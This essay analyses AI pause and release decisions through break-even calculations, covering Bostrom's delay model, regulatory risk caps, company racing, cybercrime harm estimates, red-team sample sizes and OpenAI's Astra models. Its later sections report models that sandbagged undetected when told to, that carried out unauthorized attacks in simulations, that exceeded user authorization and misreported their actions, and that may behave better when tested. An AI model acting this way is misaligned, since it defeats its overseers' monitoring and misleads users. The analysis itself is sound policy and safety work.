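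Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper considers only people now alive, even though Bostrom helped to establish the case for caring about the far future. The paper states this restriction and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Haggstrom replies that this lets Bostrom disown the policy the calculations seem to favour, and that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. His objection is about priorities and does not show that the arithmetic is wrong. But the calculation with F above supports it, because including future people lowered x* from 97% to below 1%.

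He also objects that the analysis uses a calculation of people's interests rather than their actual preferences. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of AI killing everyone in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, but this is a guess, since he cites no survey. Bostrom notes that what people say they want may reflect mistaken beliefs about the risks, or concern for their families. He expects this concern to roughly cancel out because old and young people care about each other, but this argument too covers only people now alive.

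Haggstrom's last demand is that a solid majority of people on Earth agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. An average break-even probability cannot replace this consent, because break-even probabilities differ widely between people. With a 3% discount rate and 1,400 years of life after success, the break-even probability x* is about 87% for someone who can expect to live five more years and 34% for someone who can expect to live 60. If both believed the risk was 50%, the first would gain from an immediate launch and the second would lose.

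## When a pause in AI development is worth its cost

The break-even probabilities in the last section compare building advanced AI with never building it. Most current proposals would only slow development for a while, which can be right even if giving up AI altogether would be a mistake. Another month of waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes is larger than the losses it allows.

People disagree about which losses from waiting to count. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) counts the chance that something else, such as a bioweapon, destroys humanity before superintelligence can prevent it. Suppose the AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and other dangers carry 0.1% a year. Waiting a year then lowers the 90% chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the AI's risk by more than that. Bostrom instead counts the ordinary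 deaths of people now alive, which he puts at 2.5% a year. On his figures, waiting a year has to reduce the AI's risk by about 2.2 points to be worthwhile.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers posed a 0.5% risk each year and safety work removed a tenth of the AI's remaining risk each year, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the AI's risk fell to about 4.5%. Binder also warns that selfish actors, who care about their own survival, should accept riskier launches. Spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because such people could be tempted to launch sooner if the AI were somewhat safer.

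A model on GiveWell's blog, covering 2015 to 2100, calculated how much AI risk would have to increase to cancel the benefit of AI arriving sooner and ending other dangers earlier. The median participant at one conference had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 points of that from AI. The other 14 points, spread over 85 years, come to about 0.16 points a year. AI arriving a year early would therefore raise the overall risk of extinction if the earlier arrival increased the risk from AI by more than about 3%, from 5% to 5.16%.

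### How long to wait

Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. Let x be the risk of launching today and s the continuous yearly rate at which it falls. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch. Waiting pays while

s · x > m₀ · (1 − x) − m₁

The left side is the risk that a year of safety work removes. The right side is the share of people who die during the year and would have lived through a successful launch, less a small credit for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait. The two sides are equal when

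x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, s is 0.105 and this comes to 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Bostrom gives the best delay for a range of cases, including these:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
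| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(The 31.4 years comes from Bostrom's formula. His published table repeats the 14.3 from the neighbouring column, which looks like a copying error.)

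In the 50% column, the best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths during the delay. When it is very fast, the safety work is finished soon, so a long delay isn't needed. The choice between waiting one year and waiting five therefore has two break-even rates of safety progress, about 2.7% and 81% a year, and the longer wait is better only between them. An analyst who tested only 1% and 90% would miss this range, as with the discount rate in the earlier mine example. The choice of whether to wait at all has only one break-even rate, about 2.3% a year.

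Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of a short pause. He derives 2.5% a year from an average of 40 years of remaining life, as if people died at a constant rate. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.78% of the world's population a year. The two figures differ because most deaths come late in life. A pause of a few years should be judged by the current rate, which makes the expected loss of life from waiting about a third of Bostrom's figure. If safety progress cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, waiting would then be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%, not 18.6%. From an initial risk of 20%, that means waiting several years instead of eight months. Over longer delays, the people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate, so the gap would narrow.

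Discounting usually lengthens the best delay, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. With a 50% risk and 10% progress a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, it changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. But Bostrom notes that discounting can shorten the delay if superintelligence would make life much better, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. If life after success were twice as good, a 3% rate would cut the best delay at 10% progress from 9.2 years to 6.7. In his formula, discounting starts to shorten the delay at 10% progress when life after success is about 23% better than life now, and at 1% progress when it is about 3.4 times as good.

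Safety progress may not be constant either. Bostrom expects a burst of it once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one set of assumptions, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% after that. Many of the best pauses then end when progress slows, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and pausing just before full deployment. This advice depends on the burst, whose size and length he assumed.

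He also models tests that riskier systems fail more often, so that people can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one case, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected value rises by 3% in that case and by less than 4% in every case he tried. The gains are small partly because he assumed weak and infrequent tests.

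A critic in the online discussion *The go/no-go model is not meant to show...* objects that such calculations often favour launching at a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. Waiting a century would remove nearly all the risk, but at the death rate Bostrom uses, only 8% of the people now alive would live to benefit. Anyone who also cares about later generations would find a century's wait much easier to accept.

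### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful developers or into military programmes. Regulation could add paperwork without making AI safer. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, even if nobody wanted that, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, their successors may make the same choice.

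His formula can show how high the chance of failure can be before a pause is no longer worth trying. Suppose a pause either works as planned or produces no safety progress at all. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching now gives people an average of 700 more expected years of life. A successful pause of 9.4 years raises this to 910, and a failed one lowers it to 562. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of failure is below about 60%.

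At an initial risk of 20%, the best pause is eight months. It adds less than a year to an average of 1,120 years, while a pause of the same length that fails loses 18 years, so pausing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 4%. Both limits would be higher at today's death rate and lower if a failed pause also made AI more dangerous.

The chance of failure depends on who pauses. Bostrom considers it relatively safe for a leading company to use its lead to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to continue after it is no longer needed. A tightly enforced international ban prevents work from moving abroad, but this also makes it the most likely to become permanent.

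### A cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for slowing the leading American companies:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, for example models nine months behind the latest
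- a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Limiting delay matters because a rival could overtake a company that waits too long. Gan's model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

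The hazard, or rate at which catastrophe arrives, is

hazard = (h + k · v) · e^(−S)

State hazard, h, is the danger per month of operating a model at the current level of capability. Step hazard, k, is the danger per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of progress. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. A hazard of 0.05 a month means roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in that month. Hazards can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, the chance of catastrophe within a month is 94%.

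Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose development takes 10 steps, each with a hazard of 0.01, and every month of operation adds 0.005. The total hazard is 0.15 over 10 months and 0.20 over 20 months. The slower schedule is safer only if the safety knowledge gained in the extra time cuts its total hazard by more than a quarter.

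Gan takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with most of the risk in the last three months. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

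Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the cap. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all computing power into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay.

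If safety research were less productive, the 17.2 months would lengthen in proportion. They would exceed 30 if productivity fell below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value. Below that level no policy can keep both promises. The minimum moves with the promises themselves, as Gan's formula shows:

| Delay allowed | Minimum productivity, cap of 1.6% per company | Minimum productivity, cap of 1% per company |
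|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The first two rows matter because the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's current lead at four to eight months. It allows a full year only because a rival would need time to close the gap.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. The "fitted value" was chosen to reproduce another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that outside assessment with a cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start. If the project had said 60% instead of 40%, the same procedure would give a monthly reduction of about 3.6% instead of 8.3%. The company would then need more than 31 months of learning to meet the same cap, so the two promises would be incompatible even at the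 fitted value.

The 75% risk at full speed is just as uncertain. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. He reports that a lower figure leaves the 0.57 unchanged, but this holds only because he lowers the cap in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the cap stayed at 0.0492, the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.35.

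### Learning first, then developing

The figure of 0.57 is only a necessary condition, because it assumes the company puts everything into safety research for 30 months, and a company that did so would never build the final model. Under Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety and then goes through the same 18 months of development as normal. Computing power quadruples during the first year, so capability research that would have taken 50% of the total now takes 12.5%. The company can put the other 87.5% into safety research until development is complete.

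This plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is above 0.57 mainly because development adds step hazard, which doubles the danger at the last milestone and so requires one more halving. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan can neither offer a policy that meets both promises nor rule one out.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% chance at full speed assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so a comparison at equal productivity would favour the plan even more. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, but the interruption is severe because they receive nothing for the first 30 months.

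If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then serve customers during development. The chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the loss of services by about two-thirds.

Most of the protection comes from the safety knowledge, not from the cap. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk should cap the total hazard instead, as Gan also suggests.

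Gan finds that the best time to pause is at the start, which seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. An early pause works best because early knowledge protects every later model, and the early models are not very dangerous to keep running. In the first month, research at the usual share lowers the total chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points. Even at Bostrom's high death rate, only 0.2% of people would die in a month, so counting ordinary deaths would not reverse the result. By month 15.9, the models are so dangerous to operate that another month of waiting adds more hazard than it removes.

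The two positions differ mainly in their assumptions about how safety research works. If its productivity tripled as models improved, and half of researchers' early findings were useless by the end, Gan's best start would move from the first day to month 9.2. Even then, waiting would gain little, because a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points if it starts at the best time and by 45 if it starts immediately. Waiting would also break Gan's cap if the hazard exceeded it before the pause began.

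### Whether rivals slow down too

Gan represents the rival only by a limit on delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of full speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own model improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's model improves.

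The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth as much as it actually is.

| Effective hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and permanent joint pacing from a tie is not an equilibrium |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can sustain pacing, and always racing is not an equilibrium |

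"Pacing" here means keeping AI development level with safety. The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, each company prefers to race despite the danger. The upper limit exceeds the lower one because a company that slows down alone also lets its rival catch up. If rivals did not harm each other's profits, β would be zero and the two limits would be equal.

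In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced companies are each worth 0.400 times their current profit rate if both pace and 0.345 times if both race, so both would gain from pacing. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.340, so it races too. An agreement could help these companies without changing the danger or their profits, because each needs only to believe that the other will slow down.

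Faster safety progress and more patient companies both favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide new models until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, if the hazard's maximum is also low enough, pacing collapses when secrecy lasts longer than a break-even length. Outside inspection of unreleased models could therefore support a slowdown even if the inspectors never measured risk.

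If models are already far ahead of safety, even companies that would pace in other circumstances would race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed for too long. The results are also based only on the companies' own lost profits. Companies that cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down. Companies that underestimated the danger would race even when pacing was in their interest.

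### What would reverse each proposal

If safety research achieved nothing, several of the AI Futures Project's options would have the opposite effect on the chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates each option's effect in that case, using settings that delay development by a year when research is as effective as in the fitted model.

| Option | Effect if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Raises the risk by 5.4 points |
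| Older models for AI research | Raises the risk by 16.8 points |
| Pause at the start, all computing power to customers | Lowers the risk by 4.7 points |
| The same pause after month 12.8 | Raises the risk |
| Monthly cap | The company can never finish without breaking it |

The early pause helps, even with no learning, because computing power keeps growing during it. When development resumes, the company therefore spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. This assumes that a step is no more dangerous when the company takes it quickly. If rapid steps are disproportionately dangerous, the sudden catch-up that Bostrom warns about could make the pause harmful.

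Gan also compared the options under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each option to use a year of delay. The minimum shares lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. So did a pause that moved capability researchers' computing power into safety, by 21 to 68 points. The cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of the rule about older models from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. The first two options are safer for a regulator who does not know how safety research works, although ten versions of one model are a small test.

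Amodei's year or two makes no promise about monthly risk, so it can survive much weaker safety research. Suppose the risk of launching now is 10%. The share of it that a two-year pause has to remove depends on which losses count:

| Loss counted | Share of the risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|
| Other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 2% |
| Ordinary deaths at today's rate | 13% |
| Ordinary deaths at Bostrom's rate | 45% |

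At Gan's fitted productivity, two years of safety research at the usual share would remove about 87% of later hazard. Even the 45% reduction needs only about 0.29 of that productivity, half of what the cap and the deadline together require, so a pause leaves more room for error in the productivity estimate than a guarantee does. Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years earlier. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

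Amodei's proposal is more vulnerable to what rivals do. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system during the two years, the pause removes little risk, however good the research is. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. That support could help companies that would slow down if they trusted one another, but it would not hold back a company that thought the danger too small to justify the lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where an American rule could not bind China.

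## Releasing, restricting or withholding a single AI model

A company that has finished a model can wait or choose among several levels of access. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. It can offer the model to the public through its own servers, limit it to vetted customers, or keep it for its own staff. Wider access brings more benefits but also lets more attackers use the model.

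### Expected harm under each option

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much cybercrime a capable model would add under each option. For each type of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500bn a year, with a 90% interval from $100bn to $1tn, and divide it among ten types of attack. Their reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials. For phishing, they assume that public access would add 20% to today's 80 million attempts, and that 12% of the extra 16 million would succeed, each causing $10,000 in losses. That comes to $19.2bn a year for phishing, and $67.9bn for all ten types together.

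They then scale this harm by exposure, which is 1 for public access. Open weights get 2, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. For vetted access, exposure ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

| Release option | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100bn a year | $500bn | $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
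| Open weights | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted access | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn |
| Exposure at which added harm is $1bn | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.74% |

The last row is a break-even value. The central estimate of added harm under public access is $67.9bn a year, so safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public-access level (1/67.9) to keep added harm under $1bn a year. Anterola and colleagues take the $1bn from Californian and New York laws on catastrophic AI risk. They use it only as an order of magnitude, because California's figure refers to damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9bn comes from small crimes.

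Apart from the overall cost of cybercrime, nearly all these parameters are the researchers' own illustrative priors. The researchers warn against using these priors for release decisions without independent validation.

### Which verdicts survive

Public access exceeds the limit in every column. Cybercrime would have to cost less than $7.4bn a year to change that, but victims reported $16.6bn of losses to the FBI in 2024. The estimate also leaves out the model's help to defenders. Even if that help cancelled all the added harm from phishing, fraud and other less skilled attacks, about $18bn would remain, which is still over the limit.

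Added harm from vetted access stays under $1bn in every column, but with less room for error. Exposure under vetted access averages 0.47% of exposure under public access. For added harm to reach $1bn, that share would have to be 16 times as large at the low estimate of cybercrime, 3.2 times as large at the central estimate, and only 1.6 times as large at the high one. Nobody has measured how often attackers get past vetting. At the high estimate, vetted access exceeds the stricter limit of $500m that Anterola and colleagues also consider.

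Changing one assumption can reverse the verdict on vetted access, even with the $1bn limit. The totals count only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. Suppose the criminals behind the six most common types of attack also used the model, and succeeded as often as the newcomers. Added harm would rise from $67.9bn to about $164bn under public access, and from $0.32bn to $0.82bn under vetted access. Vetted access would exceed the limit if cybercrime cost more than about $610bn a year, which is well inside the published interval. At the high estimate of cybercrime, it would add $1.6bn.

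The case against public access depends more on what criminals can already get. On the same assumptions, a public model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9bn a year. If such models are already available, releasing Mythos Preview adds the remaining $18bn, and the break-even exposure rises to 5.6%. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, the new release may add almost nothing. The delay example accounts for this with ℓ.

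### What wider access would have to be worth

A $1bn limit is a performance target. It does not compare the options, because it leaves out what users gain from the model. The same estimates can be turned into a comparison by calculating how much each widening of access would have to be worth:

| Change in access | Yearly benefit needed to break even, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Internal use to vetted access | $0.3bn |
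| Vetted access to filtered public access | $39bn |
| Filtered to unfiltered public access | $29bn |
| Public access to open weights | $68bn |

These benefits include the losses that defenders prevent with the model and the value users get beyond what they pay. If filtered public access were worth $60bn a year more than vetted access, public release would be the better choice even though it would exceed the $1bn limit many times over. If vetted access were worth only $0.1bn more than internal use, the company should use the model only internally, even though vetted access meets the limit. A regulator may still prefer a limit, because the people who benefit from a release are often not the victims of the crimes.

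### The loss-ratio rule

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a release rule for a company that doesn't know whether its model is unsafe. Let C₁ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and C₂ the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost if P(unsafe) · C₁ < P(acceptable) · C₂, which rearranges to

P(unsafe) / P(acceptable) < C₂ / C₁ = 1/L

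where L = C₁/C₂ is the loss ratio. This is the treatment threshold from medicine, expressed as odds. If a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, the company should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

In the delay example, suppose an incident will follow an immediate release. The safety work would have saved $20bn in expectation (0.4 × $50bn) at a cost of $0.3bn, so a wrong release costs $19.7bn. A needless delay costs $0.3bn, so L is about 66. Odds of 1 to 66 correspond to a probability of 1.5%, which is the break-even value of p found earlier.

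### Why rare harms escape testing

A company can lower its odds by testing the model with harmful requests and finding that it refuses them all. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives a harmful answer at rate p, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With even starting odds and L = 100, this factor has to fall to 0.01. The last column below shows the chance that an unsafe model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

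| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Prompts needed, with no harmful answers | Chance of passing 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 921,028 | 99.5% |

AdvBench can miss rare harms because safe and unsafe models would both probably pass. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 0.01% passes about 95% of the time, compared with about 97% for an acceptable model. Yet the unsafe model would give about 100 harmful answers to a million similar requests after release. A pass does support the narrower claim that the harm rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

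The sample sizes depend on the company's initial probability that the model is unsafe and on the harm rate it regards as acceptable. At a harm rate of 1%, a company that starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe needs 478 prompts instead of 915. If the acceptable harm rate is 0.9% instead of 0.5%, the company needs about 4,560 prompts. Prompts are also rarely independent, because testers write many variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the company needs about 3,100 prompts to learn as much as it would from 915 independent ones.

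Kaur's table also holds L at 100 while the harm rate falls, which makes sense only if rarer harms are more severe. If every harmful answer did the same damage, a model with a tenth of the harm rate would do a tenth of the damage, and L would fall to 10. The company would then need 4,602 prompts at a rate of 0.1%, not 9,204. At 0.01%, L would be 1, and even odds that the model is safe would justify releasing it without any test. The impractically large samples are for harms that are both rare and catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon.

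More skilled testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose expert attackers spend weeks on each attempt and break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Three independent failures to break the model are then enough for L = 100. If the attackers break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, it takes 12. These rates are invented, and to estimate the real ones a company would have to try its testers on models it already knows to be acceptable or unsafe. No amount of testing helps much if the prompts differ from those attackers will use, or if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

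### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies' published safety policies mostly use capability thresholds instead of calculations like these. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), some companies stop development or release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, require progressively stronger safeguards. Companies often leave out the safety margins that European guidance calls for.

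Neither use involves comparing release with its alternatives. A company's policy can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how strong they must be or whether vetted access would be better than public access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The criteria follow earlier work led by one of the researchers, so the totals partly reflect the researchers' own view of what a policy should be. The low scores on defining acceptable risk are easier to check, because the policies rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them.

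Policies also differ in what they cover. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, completed the simulated network attack in two of ten trials, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The result therefore triggered nothing under the policy, though Anthropic could still take precautions outside it. Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule under which any completed attack would trigger safeguards, provided the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. They intend this condition to prevent one lucky run from triggering safeguards, but a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the rule in 40% of ten-trial tests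 and 95% of 60-trial tests.

Capability thresholds are harder to manipulate than break-even values because a company can fix a threshold before it knows how much money a release would bring in. A break-even value changes with the estimated benefits of release, and the company that wants to release the model makes that estimate. But crossing a capability threshold only triggers work on safeguards, and someone must still judge when the safeguards are good enough. An exposure target such as 1.5% could set that standard if auditors could measure exposure.

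### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its next model, and by 1 September it had confirmed that capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and concluded that these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released Astra two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version could review code for security flaws but not create exploits, and that trusted users would get more advanced features later.

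OpenAI therefore combined public access to most of the model with vetted access to its most dangerous features, an option missing from Anterola and colleagues' list. They estimate that 73% of added harm comes from phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms, and these attacks mostly don't need the restricted features. But they also assume that AI would add only $0.24bn a year to losses from attacks through unknown flaws and compromised suppliers, which makes their estimates a poor fit for Astra. If public access to an Astra-like model added about $15bn to these losses, a quarter of their current level, even fully vetted access would reach the $1bn limit.

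OpenAI's main evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. If attackers made the same requests of both models, Astra would still be more dangerous if each successful request did more than 4.8 times as much damage as one to Sol. This is plausible because Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed as Critical.

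If refusals were the only safeguard, the 8.5% would put exposure at nearly six times the 1.5% limit. To meet the limit, OpenAI's other defences, which include automated filters and account monitoring, would have to stop about 83% of the requests that got past the model's refusals. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what share they actually stop. The comparison is rough, since the 1.5% is for a different model and these requests were probably harder to refuse than most.

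OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if there were 1,000, about 0.3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When researchers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Astra's good behaviour also did not carry over to simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, where it was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks through suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

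Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, in which case tasks sent directly through its programming interface would simply stop. But OpenAI's announcements don't quantify the harm from these interruptions, the benefits of release or the remaining risk. They also don't give a break-even value, such as how often the safeguards could fail before withholding Astra would be better.

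### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had sometimes exceeded what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety always involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint reported that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

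Those are the two sides of a break-even calculation, but Jain's reported remarks don't include how many extra completed tasks would justify one more unauthorized action, or a figure for the bar. The reasons concern the model's behaviour and not a new level of ability, so a company can withhold a model that hasn't crossed another capability threshold.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably gave up much less benefit than withholding its predecessor would have, because users could keep GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also reports that OpenAI will train the underlying model further for later versions. In the delay example, cutting the benefits forgone from $0.3bn to $0.1bn lowers the break-even probability of an incident from 1.5% to 0.5%. A company could therefore release one model and withhold an equally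 risky successor without becoming more cautious. OpenAI may have reasoned this way or applied a fixed standard, and outsiders would need its estimates of the benefits and risks to tell which.

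## Scenario discovery for AI policy, and how to use its results

A company that keeps its estimates of risk and benefit private could still publish the conditions under which its decision would be wrong. Scenario discovery is designed to find such conditions, but nobody appears to have published a study that applies it to an AI policy.

Writers on online forums have proposed robust decision making (RDM) for AI governance at least twice. One sketched a simulation of developers, regulators, governments and the public. It included uncertain inputs such as the number of secret AI projects, and policies such as licences, audits and monitoring of the chip supply. Another writer suggested in 2026 building a shared open-source model that think tanks could adapt. That writer knew of nobody doing such work in AI governance, and no completed study appears to have followed by October 2026. Neither proposal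 included the equations that link a policy to its results, which would be the hardest part to defend. Gan's comparison of ways to slow AI development is closer to an RDM study, but it covers ten assumptions about safety research rather than thousands of futures.

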